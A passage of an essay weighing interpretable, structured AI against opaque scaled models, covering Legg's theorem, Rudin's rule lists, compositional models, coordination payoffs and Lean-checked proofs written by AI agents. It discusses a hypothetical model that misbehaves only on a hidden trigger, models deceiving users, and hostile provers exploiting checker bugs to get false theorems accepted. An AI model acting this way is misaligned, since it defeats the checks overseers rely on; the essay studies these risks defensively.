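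A commenter on Wentworth's essay objects that size matters too. If a structured model needs five unlabelled numbers for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the structured model is easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in practice. The commenter expects structured models to reach roughly that size if anyone scales them up to general intelligence.

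### Guessing how the world divides up

In November 2025 Wentworth criticised attempts to design networks to be readable from the start. Wentworth believes that the world and a network trained on it both largely divide into natural categories. But a designer who chooses a readable architecture has to guess what those categories are.

One guess might be that the world divides up like a decision tree, a series of questions with a branch for each answer. Researchers have already tried something close to this with random forests, which combine many decision trees and were popular in the 2000s. A person can follow one small tree, but working forests were hard to follow and performed badly by today's standards.

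A wrong guess is especially damaging because it teaches the designer so little. The trained model looks like a mess, which shows that the guess was wrong but not which detail caused the problem. For example, if a design has 20 yes-or-no choices, it has 2²⁰ versions, or slightly more than a million, and one failure might rule out only one of them. Wentworth compares the designer to someone who draws a map of New York without looking at the city, then tries to correct it, still without looking. The remedy is to study the world, or networks trained on it, until there is evidence for every detail of the design.

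Designers of grammars had much better feedback than Wentworth expects designers of networks to get. When the 2005 parser failed on "Through which states does the Mississippi run?", its designers could see exactly which construction was missing, but the list of repairs still had no obvious end.

Leo Gao replied to Wentworth that crude guesses had already brought progress. A sparse autoencoder relies on roughly one guess, that only a few features are active at a time. This can't be the whole truth about how the world divides up, yet the features the autoencoder finds are closer to recognisable concepts than neurons are. OpenAI's sparse models add a second guess, that each feature interacts with only a few others. Computations that had required many interconnected features then fitted into small circuits. If designers had to get nearly everything right before they saw any improvement, neither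 guess should have helped. Gao therefore proposes adding constraints gradually and checking each time whether the model gets easier or harder to understand.

This is a good answer to the most extreme version of Wentworth's claim, the only version Gao says the evidence rules out. But it assumes that researchers can tell when a model has become easier to understand. In a discussion of *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, one researcher warns about pruning, which removes parts of a model until only a small circuit is left. With enough parts to choose from, pruning can remove ones whose effects cancel out, leaving a circuit that gives the right answer even though the full model reached it in some other way. A designer who trusted such circuits would therefore get some wrong feedback.

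### Where a learner keeps its facts

Suppose someone did write a short, clear program for intelligence. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks whether its source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If so, the code would also have to cover the tires that aren't black, the black ones that look brown with mud on them, and so on for everything else in the world, which would make it too long for anyone to understand. Otherwise, the program would have to learn about tires for itself. Its learning algorithm might well be simple and readable, but Byrnes had already pointed out in a comment on a related essay that GPT-3's learning algorithm was too.

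An algorithm could also fall between these options, learning its own facts but storing them in a format that people understand in advance. The 2005 parser did this on a small scale. It learned that "states" was a noun without anyone specifying it, and stored this as a lexicon entry that a linguist could read. The hope would be to do the same with a billion concepts.

Wyeth is pessimistic about this in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), the essay Byrnes commented on. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it "learns and self-modifies, and eventually it looks like noise". Transformers are one reason to think so, since their training code is fairly simple but the trained models are extremely complicated.

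Another reason involves compression. Understanding is partly a way of compressing information, because someone who understands a subject can remember a rule instead of a long list of cases. A file compressed as far as possible looks random to anyone who can't unpack it, since any remaining pattern would allow more compression. Wyeth imagines that deep knowledge would look much the same from outside. Wyeth describes the essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", and its most substantial mathematics is a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

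### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it.

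Legg first proves that every predictor p has a sequence that defeats it. To produce the sequence, run the predictor and always write down the opposite of its guess:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), ...

For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always expect the latest symbol to repeat. It gets every symbol wrong on the very simple sequence 101010..., continued without end. It guesses 0 but the first symbol is 1, then it guesses 1 but the second symbol is 0, and so on.

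A program that generates the defeating sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses. If c is the length of that instruction, the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. The sequence that defeats p can't be one of these, so its complexity is greater than n. It is also at most K(p) + c. Therefore

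K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity n must be about that complex itself. Legg also proves that it need not be much more complex. When n is above some threshold, which Legg puts on the order of 1,000, we can't prove within a given system of mathematics that any particular program is such a predictor.

Wyeth connects this to how people use language models. A trained model can still learn new patterns from the text in its prompt. The predictor is then the whole trained model, including all its weights, and it is very complex, as one would expect from the theorem.

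The theorem is less relevant to real models than it first appears, because it concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a certain complexity. The sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. It tries all programs up to a certain length, and increases both the length and the running time as it reads more symbols. This takes too much computation for anyone to use it to predict text. A practical predictor may have to store a great deal of knowledge because it has so much less time, but Legg's theorem does not prove that.

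Complexity in Legg's sense is also different from disorder. Supporters of symbolic world-models give the example of Wikipedia, which is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but has titles and links that let a reader find a particular fact quickly. A string of random digits could be just as complex and have no organisation. So the theorem doesn't rule out a large but well-organised model, though it doesn't show how to train one either. The designer would still have to find the right headings, which is Wentworth's problem again.

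Wikipedia also contains a lot of repetition, which maximal compression would remove. A readable model may therefore have to be bigger than an unreadable one that contains the same knowledge. Wyeth does not think the search for better algorithms is pointless, and expects deeper understanding to make them somewhat more elegant and, hopefully, much safer.

### Four cases or one?

Sutton's argument generalises from past cases, so it matters how many separate cases there are. A small calculation with illustrative starting figures shows why.

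Someone might give the rule "structured systems always lose to scale in the end" a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, before looking at the history. If the rule is true, structured systems were certain to lose in chess, speech, vision and semantics. If it is false, and they had an even and independent chance in each field, the probability of four losses was (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The four losses are therefore 16 times as likely if the rule is true, which raises its odds to 16:4 and its probability to 80%.

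But Sutton gives the same "ultimate reason" for all the cases, the falling cost of computation. Suppose, then, that even without a general rule there was some chance s that cheap computing would tip all four fields the same way in this period. The chance of four losses without the rule becomes

s + (1 − s)/16

| Chance of a shared cause (s) | Chance of four losses without the rule | The four losses multiply the odds by | Probability of the rule afterwards |
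|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 16% | 6.4 | 62% |
| 50% | 53% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

A single independent case would double the odds. If there is a 50% chance that the four cases share a cause, all four together would slightly less than double them. Adding Go to the list would hardly help, since it is so similar to chess. Sutton also chose prominent examples of the lesson rather than counting every attempt to use structure, so the list may leave out cases where structure survived.

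When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after AI reached human level, Sutton called it an observation about one 70-year period and said "it doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

A shared cause is still useful for prediction, because one can ask whether it will affect the next case. Faster computers did almost nothing to improve hand-written grammars, but they do improve sparse networks, which learn from data as other networks do. Cheap computing would make sparse networks lose to opaque ones only if opaque networks improved more for the same money.

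## The case that the history does not carry over to safety

The losing methods on Sutton's list all lost on performance, and nobody needed to know how the winning chess program or speech recogniser would behave in situations that no test had covered. A safety case, a developer's argument that a system is safe to use, depends on knowing how the system will behave in such situations. If transparency can provide that knowledge, an interpretable system might be worth building even if it performs worse on every benchmark.

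### What tests leave open

Testing gives some assurance. A system that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So after 10,000 such tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the system fails on less than about 0.03% of inputs. That is enough for a program that answers questions about US geography. But a system with a million users a day could still fail 300 of them, which is far too many if a single failure could be catastrophic.

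The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not be true for advanced AI. Developers train and test systems partly in simulations, and nobody can simulate everything a system running a large company might face. People also change their behaviour once a system is in use, sometimes to exploit it. And some things cannot appear in training. In 2020, for example, nobody knew the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a challenge to codebreakers. A system that misbehaved only when it saw those factors would have passed every test anyone could write.

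One proposal in alignment research is therefore that developers should inspect a system before deployment to answer two questions: is it able to cause human extinction, and might it try? The answers have to rest on facts that people can check before the system runs. It wouldn't help to define an agent as anything whose behaviour we can best predict by assuming it has a goal, because we would have to watch the system behave first.

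This proposal accepts the bitter lesson. Its supporters doubt that people can design a very capable transparent model by hand, so they want training to favour transparent models. Many different networks perform about equally well on a given task, and supporters hope that gradient descent can find a readable one among them with little loss of performance. Developers also want to avoid a catastrophe, so they would presumably hold back a system if they could see that it was dangerous.

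Critics expect the cost to be much higher. Researchers spent years studying a single image classifier before they came close to understanding its mechanisms. Even if the work grew only in proportion to model size, a fully understood system might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. Engineers designed laptops to be understandable, yet probably no single person understands, down to the logic gates, how a laptop loads a web page.

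### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related case about models that courts and hospitals already use. She objects to building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation matched the original everywhere, people could use the explanation and throw the original away, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

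An explanation can mislead even when its predictions closely match those of the original model. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. In Rudin's datasets both are correlated with race, so a second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. The explanation for a defendant's high-risk score would then be that he was black, although the original model never used race.

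Rudin's argument is a little too strong as a claim about all explanations, because an explanation can leave out details without being false. "This program sorts names alphabetically" can be completely true of a program and much shorter than its code. But someone still has to check that the explanation is true and that it leaves out nothing dangerous.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of this list of rules:

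1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from data. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

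With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Searching all possible lists would take too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

The short list is also less likely to contain an error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 73% for a form with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% for a form with three.

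COMPAS, though, is poor evidence about scale. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that three rules can do as well as a long, secret questionnaire, but not that they can do as well as a large neural network.

Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant, because interpretability improved performance there. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the researchers could understand the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful inputs.

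Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is mainly about structured data with meaningful features. A column headed "prior offences" means something before training starts, because a person has already decided what to record. Text doesn't come with such columns. In GeoQuery the hard part was getting from an English question to the table of facts, and Rudin's courtroom example begins after that step. She argues that designers can also build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but her results give little reason to expect the same of language models. Her warning about unfaithful explanations applies much better to language, since it does not depend on the kind of data.

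### Cars and elephants

In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) argues that if researchers learned enough to make AI systems highly interpretable and still competitive, they should build safe systems from the ground up instead of modifying unsafe ones. In Krueger's analogy, a mechanic can fit the missing parts to a car that doesn't run and end up with a safe vehicle, but an elephant, which already moves, is hard to make as safe as a car. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, Krueger restates this as the contrast between engineering a system and reverse engineering it.

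Wentworth objected that nobody knows how to build the car, and that studying trained networks is a way to learn the principles its engine would run on. Krueger replied that not knowing those principles makes reverse engineering harder too, because people would have to learn them by using the tools. Researchers also usually give a different reason for studying trained networks. They mostly hope to catch a model doing something bad, such as deceiving its users, and then withhold it, change how they build models or train the behaviour away.

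Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, thought this more modest aim weakened Krueger's argument. Someone may be able to tell that a model is deceiving people without understanding every part of it, but building an equally capable model from scratch would require understanding far more. So reverse engineering could succeed well before engineering became possible.

Which of them is right depends on what the safety case has to show. Partial understanding may be enough to look for one known danger. To rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, a developer needs something closer to a complete account, and a designer who knows what each part is for already has some of it. Few of today's systems built to be interpretable give their designers all of that knowledge. A sparse network, for example, is trained to be easier to examine, but someone still has to work out what its circuits do.

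The builders of semantic parsers knew the principle behind every part, which made the parsers cars in Krueger's sense. Some researchers who worked on compositional meaning have since tried to bring that advantage to AI in general.

### From compositional meaning to interpretability

Christopher Potts, whose defence of interpretability research came up in the previous section, co-authored the 2013 sentiment treebank with Socher. Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark took a more mathematical route when they set out to combine the grammar of compositional semantics with word vectors learned from text. In *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010), they point out that logical semantics could build the meaning of a sentence but could not measure how similar two meanings were. Word vectors could show that "cat" is close to "dog" but came with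 no rule for combining vectors into the meaning of a sentence.

Their grammar gives each word a type, which works much like a category in CCG. A noun has type n and a sentence has type s. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, where nʳ cancels a noun on the left and nˡ cancels a noun on the right. "Dogs eat bread" is therefore grammatical, because its types reduce to s:

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s

Each cancellation corresponds to a calculation on the word meanings. A noun is a vector. A transitive verb is a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers, with one dimension for the subject, one for the object and one for the resulting sentence. The kth number in the meaning of the sentence is

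sentenceₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ subjectᵢ × verbᵢₖⱼ × objectⱼ

An invented example makes this easier to follow. Let noun vectors have two numbers, for how much the thing is an animal and how much it is food, and let the meaning of a sentence be a single number for how plausible it is. "Dogs" is (0.9, 0.1) and "bread" is (0, 1). "Eat" is this table:

| | Object is an animal | Object is food |
|---|---|---|
| Subject is an animal | 0.2 | 1 |
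| Subject is food | 0 | 0 |

"Dogs eat bread" comes out as 0.9 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 × 1 = 0.9, and "Bread eats dogs" as 0. If we added the word vectors instead, the two sentences would have the same meaning.

Every sentence is in the same space whatever its grammar, so a program can measure how similar any two are. If every number has to be 0 or 1, the result is a true-or-false semantics in the style of Montague. The drawback is that with 300 numbers for each noun and each sentence, one transitive verb needs 300³ numbers, or 27 million. Coecke and colleagues left the implementation for later.

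Fourteen years later, Coecke and Clark were at the quantum computing company Quantinuum and applied the same mathematics to interpretability. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), their paper with Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, describes a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, with a function for each box. In their terms, a model is compositionally interpretable if people can give a meaning to every part of its diagram. An ordinary neural network can also be drawn this way, so having a diagram isn't enough. Rule lists like Rudin's meet this condition, and so do language models whose diagrams follow the grammar of the text.

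In a later version of the language model, each person in a story is a wire and each verb is a box that acts on the wires of the people involved. In the diagram for "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", no path leads from Claire to Bob, so nothing about Claire can affect the model's final information about Bob, whatever numbers training puts in the boxes. A reader can prove this without running the model, and tests cannot give that kind of assurance. The reader can also replace "hired" with "fired" and check that the answer to "Is Bob employed?" changes.

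This guarantee covers the connections between the parts but not what happens inside them. The label "hired" shows which word a box belongs to, but the numbers in the box may be as hard to interpret as any word vector. Tull and colleagues recognise this, and distinguish between naming a part and giving a meaning to each value it can take. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) warn that a label can mislead if nobody has checked it against what the part does (a later section discusses this problem). They require each label to agree with what its part does, and propose a mathematical framework for reorganising trained networks into simpler parts without changing what the networks compute.

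Tull and colleagues also admit that compositionally interpretable models are "not easy to obtain". A parser can supply the diagram for text, but they do not know where the structure would come from for most other data. Like Rudin, they think some decisions matter enough to justify the effort.

### An experiment with walking actors

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, built a small model of this kind. They generated simple stories about people who walk, turn, follow one another or go the opposite way. The model had to decide whether two of the people ended up going in the same direction, so guessing would be right half the time. In one set of stories people could walk only north or south, and in the other they could also walk east or west.

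The boxes in the diagrams were small quantum circuits, which handle tensors naturally. Duneau and colleagues trained them on an ordinary computer, using stories with at most eight people, and combined them to process longer ones. On stories with up to 20 people, the two-direction model got every answer right and the four-direction model stayed above 80%. They also ran 369 two-direction stories, with up to 30 people, on a quantum computer and found no significant drop in accuracy.

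GPT-4 scored about 50% on 3,756 two-direction and 4,368 four-direction stories, no better than guessing. A small transformer trained on the same stories did no better on the longer ones. But Duneau and colleagues say that no fair direct comparison is possible. For their own model, they replaced every name with "person" and built in facts such as that turning around is the same as turning left twice. They tested GPT-4 in April 2024, giving it 50 stories at a time, so the result has little bearing on current models.

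What they found inside their own models matters more for safety. In the two-direction model, "turns around" was a rotation of slightly the wrong size. The error was so small that the model still got a perfect test score, but it built up with repetition. Thirty turns in a row had about the same effect as one, when they should have cancelled out.

The four-direction model had a bigger problem because Duneau and colleagues had given each person one qubit, a unit of quantum memory that can reliably store only one of two values. The model treated north and west as nearly the same direction, and south and east as another. It still scored above 80% because few of the stories ended with the two people at right angles. Accuracy fell when the researchers added a left or right turn to the end of the stories, as expected from this explanation.

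In this small example, inspection did find faults that good scores had hidden. But the inspection was about as easy as it could be, because the researchers had built in some of the facts, leaving the four-direction model only one kind of turn and one kind of interaction to learn. They could also have found its main fault by sorting the test results by the angle between the two people, though someone would have had to think of doing that.

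The method also still has the old problem of coverage. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) found that an ordinary neural version scored within 5% of the quantum one on two of the tests, so the approach does not depend on quantum hardware. But Duneau deliberately used a fragment of English without idioms, compound nouns or words whose meaning depends on context. *Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts* (2025) presents a way to turn long real-world texts into such circuits, and notes that no earlier approach had covered text of that kind widely. After a text is converted, the circuits must still learn to do something useful with it.

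### Agreeing to use the weaker method

Even if readable systems stay weaker, they might still be adopted by agreement. When two methods compete freely, people choose the one that works better. But if the stronger system would probably kill everyone and the weaker one probably wouldn't, everyone has a reason to agree to use the weaker one.

The obvious objection is that someone will break the agreement. Suppose two developers each choose between a readable and an opaque system. A developer who is alone in choosing the opaque one takes business worth g from the other. Each opaque system also creates a risk of disaster, with an expected cost of c to *both* developers. The first developer's payoffs are then:

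| | Rival's system is readable | Rival's system is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Own system is readable | 0 | −g − c |
| Own system is opaque | g − c | −2c |

Whatever the rival does, switching from readable to opaque changes a developer's payoff by g − c. If g is greater than c, both developers switch and each ends up with −2c, when each would have had 0 if both had stayed readable. A penalty larger than g − c would remove the incentive to switch, but a law or treaty would have to impose it, and inspectors would need a way to detect a secret opaque system.

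If c is greater than g, the two developers don't need an agreement, because even a purely self-interested developer would avoid the opaque system. So the problem comes from developers who think the risk is small or who don't expect to bear much of the harm. Even when there are many developers, one who chooses the opaque system is enough to cause the problem.

The temptation also shrinks as readable systems improve, since g depends on how far behind they are. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs equally well. That rule applies only where the gap has already closed, whereas the coordination argument would require developers to accept a worse product.

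An agreement to use a weaker method makes sense only if that method can still do the job. Some sceptics think that systems built on logic and rules would never do what people want from advanced AI, even with decades more work. If they are right, agreeing to use only such systems would amount to agreeing to stop developing advanced AI, and at least one of these sceptics does favour a worldwide halt.

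## The case for keeping structure outside the main model

The third camp would keep the stronger, opaque system but insist on answers that people can check. Someone who can check an answer doesn't need to know how the model found it, and checking is easiest when the answer is in a formal language. On this view, formal languages like the ones the grammars produced are still useful, even though the grammars failed as a way to build language systems. Opaque models now write database queries and proofs, and pass problems to programs that follow explicit rules.

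### Queries that a database can run

Text-to-SQL, which continues the work on GeoQuery, is the task of turning a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A language model receives the question and the names of the database's tables and columns, and writes the query token by token. The database then runs the query. In many systems, the model receives any error message and can try again. No lexicon entry ties a word in the question to a part of the query, but anyone who knows SQL can read the query.

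Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, discuss a question about which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Slightly simplified, the query is:

```
SELECT School FROM schools
WHERE DOC = 31
ORDER BY "Enrollment (K-12)" DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The second line keeps only state special schools, which have the code 31. The third sorts them by enrolment, largest first, and the fourth returns the top one. The query runs and returns a school, but it answers a slightly different question, because "K-12" includes kindergarten.

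A person wrote this query, and it was listed as the correct answer in BIRD, a widely used benchmark. Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD questions they examined, so evidently few people had read the queries carefully, although anyone could have.

In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% on BIRD and GPT-5.5 about 72.8%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. BIRD's figure for data engineers and database students is 92.96%. Progress has been faster on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2025), whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns. On one version, an early agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.58, and by May 2026 the leading system scored 90.31.

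The annotation errors make these scores hard to interpret. When Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%. Another's fell from 71% to 69%, partly because it had made some of the same mistakes as the annotators, such as counting duplicates. The later version of their paper, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026), reports an annotation error rate of 62.8% for Spider 2.0, though XLANG Lab has revised some questions since the original audit.

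A query shows exactly which rows and columns produced an answer, but not why the model chose the kindergarten column. A user who can't read SQL can't check the query and has to trust the answer.

### Proofs from an untrusted prover

A person has to judge whether a query fits the question, but a program can do nearly all of the checking of a proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a program can check it. It treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that every function in a proof receives the kind of input it requires, much as a CCG parser checks that "border" has a noun phrase on its right.

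Subramanian's lecture notes in *Lean* (2026) connect this design to AI. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. A sound kernel will reject every bad proof, however many a careless or hostile prover submits, so if a proof passes, the theorem is true.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean had checked. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to a technical report by Anthropic, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. About 7% of the substantive lines came from failed early attempts, in which the agents had lost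 track of the project. A human referee might have worried about those lines, but Lean's kernel checks them like any others.

The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, was formalized in October. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean, and had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. One was a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided it with a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

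Nobody will read 43 million lines, and a finished proof is weak evidence of how the agents found it. It is even weaker evidence of what the same model would do when it isn't asked for a proof.

Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of the false statement would pass. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be worse, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass.

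For Fermat's theorem, a tool confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched the one in Mathlib, a library that human experts check. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some define the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad, because extra groups on the list only make the theorem easier to prove.

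Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The checker can fail too. Lean's reference manual has a procedure for high-risk cases, including proofs from "unaligned AI". A person writes the statement in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and rechecks it outside the sandbox with the kernel, an independent checker or both. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that would have let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even with comparator. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and a single proof could exploit both.

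Two checkers protect well against accidents, because the same accident is unlikely to fool both. They protect less well against a prover that searches for a flaw in each. Buzzard therefore looked for signs of cheating in the Fermat proof, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports. An agent flagged about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and they turned out to define a convenience for writing proofs. People still have to trust the theorem's statement and the checker, but that is much less to trust than 13 million lines of Claude's code.

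### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some alignment researchers want similar proofs about how an AI system behaves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a family of methods with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
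- The verifier provides a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In an invented example, an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model would be a set of equations for how insulin, meals and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require blood sugar to stay above a safe minimum. The verifier would have to show that the pump's doses meet this requirement for every combination of meals and exercise that the equations allow. One way to do this is to check each dose before the pump delivers it, which doesn't require understanding the network that proposed the dose.

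Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), that proof is the only way to make very capable AI controllable. They argue that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so people should build software and hardware that provably cannot break certain rules. Finding the proofs might require an untrusted AI system, but checking them would not. They also hope to extract what an opaque neural network has learned into ordinary, more readable code, prove things about that code, and run it in place of the network.

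The main objection is that writing the specification is harder than building the verifier. The insulin pump's specification has an obvious gap, because a pump that never delivers insulin would satisfy it by keeping blood sugar above the minimum, and would eventually kill the patient. An upper limit fixes this, but only if somebody notices the gap. It is much harder to state mathematically what a system that runs a company or does biological research must never do, because a rule like "don't harm anyone" would first need a precise definition of harm.

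The world model may have gaps as well. Suppose that the certificate limits the probability of harm to ε if the world model is adequate, and that there is a probability δ that it isn't. All we then know is that

P(harm) ≤ δ + (1 − δ)ε

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the limit is still about 1%. A better verifier can reduce only ε. To reduce δ, people have to find what is missing from the equations, such as the effect of an infection on blood sugar.

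A proof about a program can also fail to hold for the machine that runs it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text. By its mathematical definition, the function should return nothing when asked for a piece at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug was not in Lean's kernel, and Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler. A safety proof for an AI system would need to state just as clearly what it assumes about the compiler, the chips and whatever else the system depends on.

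Dalrymple and colleagues present the guarantee as relative to the world model, so the objection doesn't refute them, but it does raise the old problem of coverage. Engineers may be able to write down most of what matters for an insulin pump, much as linguists could write a grammar for questions about US geography. A general-purpose system would need a world model that covered people, institutions and other AI systems, yet was readable enough for someone to judge what was missing. AI could help to write it, but people would face the same task as the readers of Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions, without a theorem that could show a definition was wrong. Safeguarded AI, a British programme, has tried to develop the approach (a later section covers its funding).

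### Language models joined to parsers

A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to explicit symbolic rules. Hite, Saud and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and ASP*, built one that solves logic puzzles using both a language model and AMR, the graph format for sentence meanings. In one puzzle, five children stand in line at a zoo. Each has a different favourite animal and a different balloon, and the clues determine who has what. The system works as follows:

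1. GPT-4o lists the categories, such as children, animals and places in line, and writes out their members as facts.
2. GPT-4o identifies which categories pair off one to one. An ordinary program turns this into rules, for example that each child has exactly one place in line.
3. GPT-4o splits the clues into simple sentences with a consistent vocabulary. One clue mentions in passing that the girl who likes tigers isn't Naomi, and this becomes "Naomi's favorite animal is not the tigers."
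4. A neural parser turns each sentence into an AMR graph, which has an explicit marker for "not".
5. Another program matches the graph to the facts and rules and writes a constraint, in this case `:- favorite_animal_of("Naomi","tigers").` The symbol at the start rules out any solution in which the rest is true.
6. A solver searches for an arrangement that satisfies all the rules and constraints.

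The system solved this puzzle and a harder one about five houses, but only after someone corrected the parser's output by hand. The parser had left the "not" out of the graph for "Johan is not last in line", which would have forced Johan into last place. The other clues put him second, so the solver would have found no solution and someone would have noticed. In a puzzle with fewer clues, the same mistake could have produced a wrong answer that still followed from the rules.

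A reader can inspect every step after the fourth and trace a wrong constraint to a sentence. The first four steps rely on neural networks, and a reader can check them only by comparing their output with the original puzzle. The programs also depend on hand-written rules for words such as "middle" and "next to", and "behind" did not have one yet. This is the GeoQuery problem on a smaller scale. Two puzzles are too few to show that the system is reliable, and Hite and colleagues did not compare it with a language model working alone.

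In *Towards Reliable Compositional Behavior in QALD Systems*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano reverse this division of labour, using explicit rules to combine word meanings into many candidate queries and a trained language model to choose between them. If the parts are in the lexicon, a system that can handle "birth name of Angela Merkel" and "birth place of Barack Obama" can also build the query for Merkel's birth place. However, the lexicon has to cover every way people might express a property, and trying many combinations is slow.

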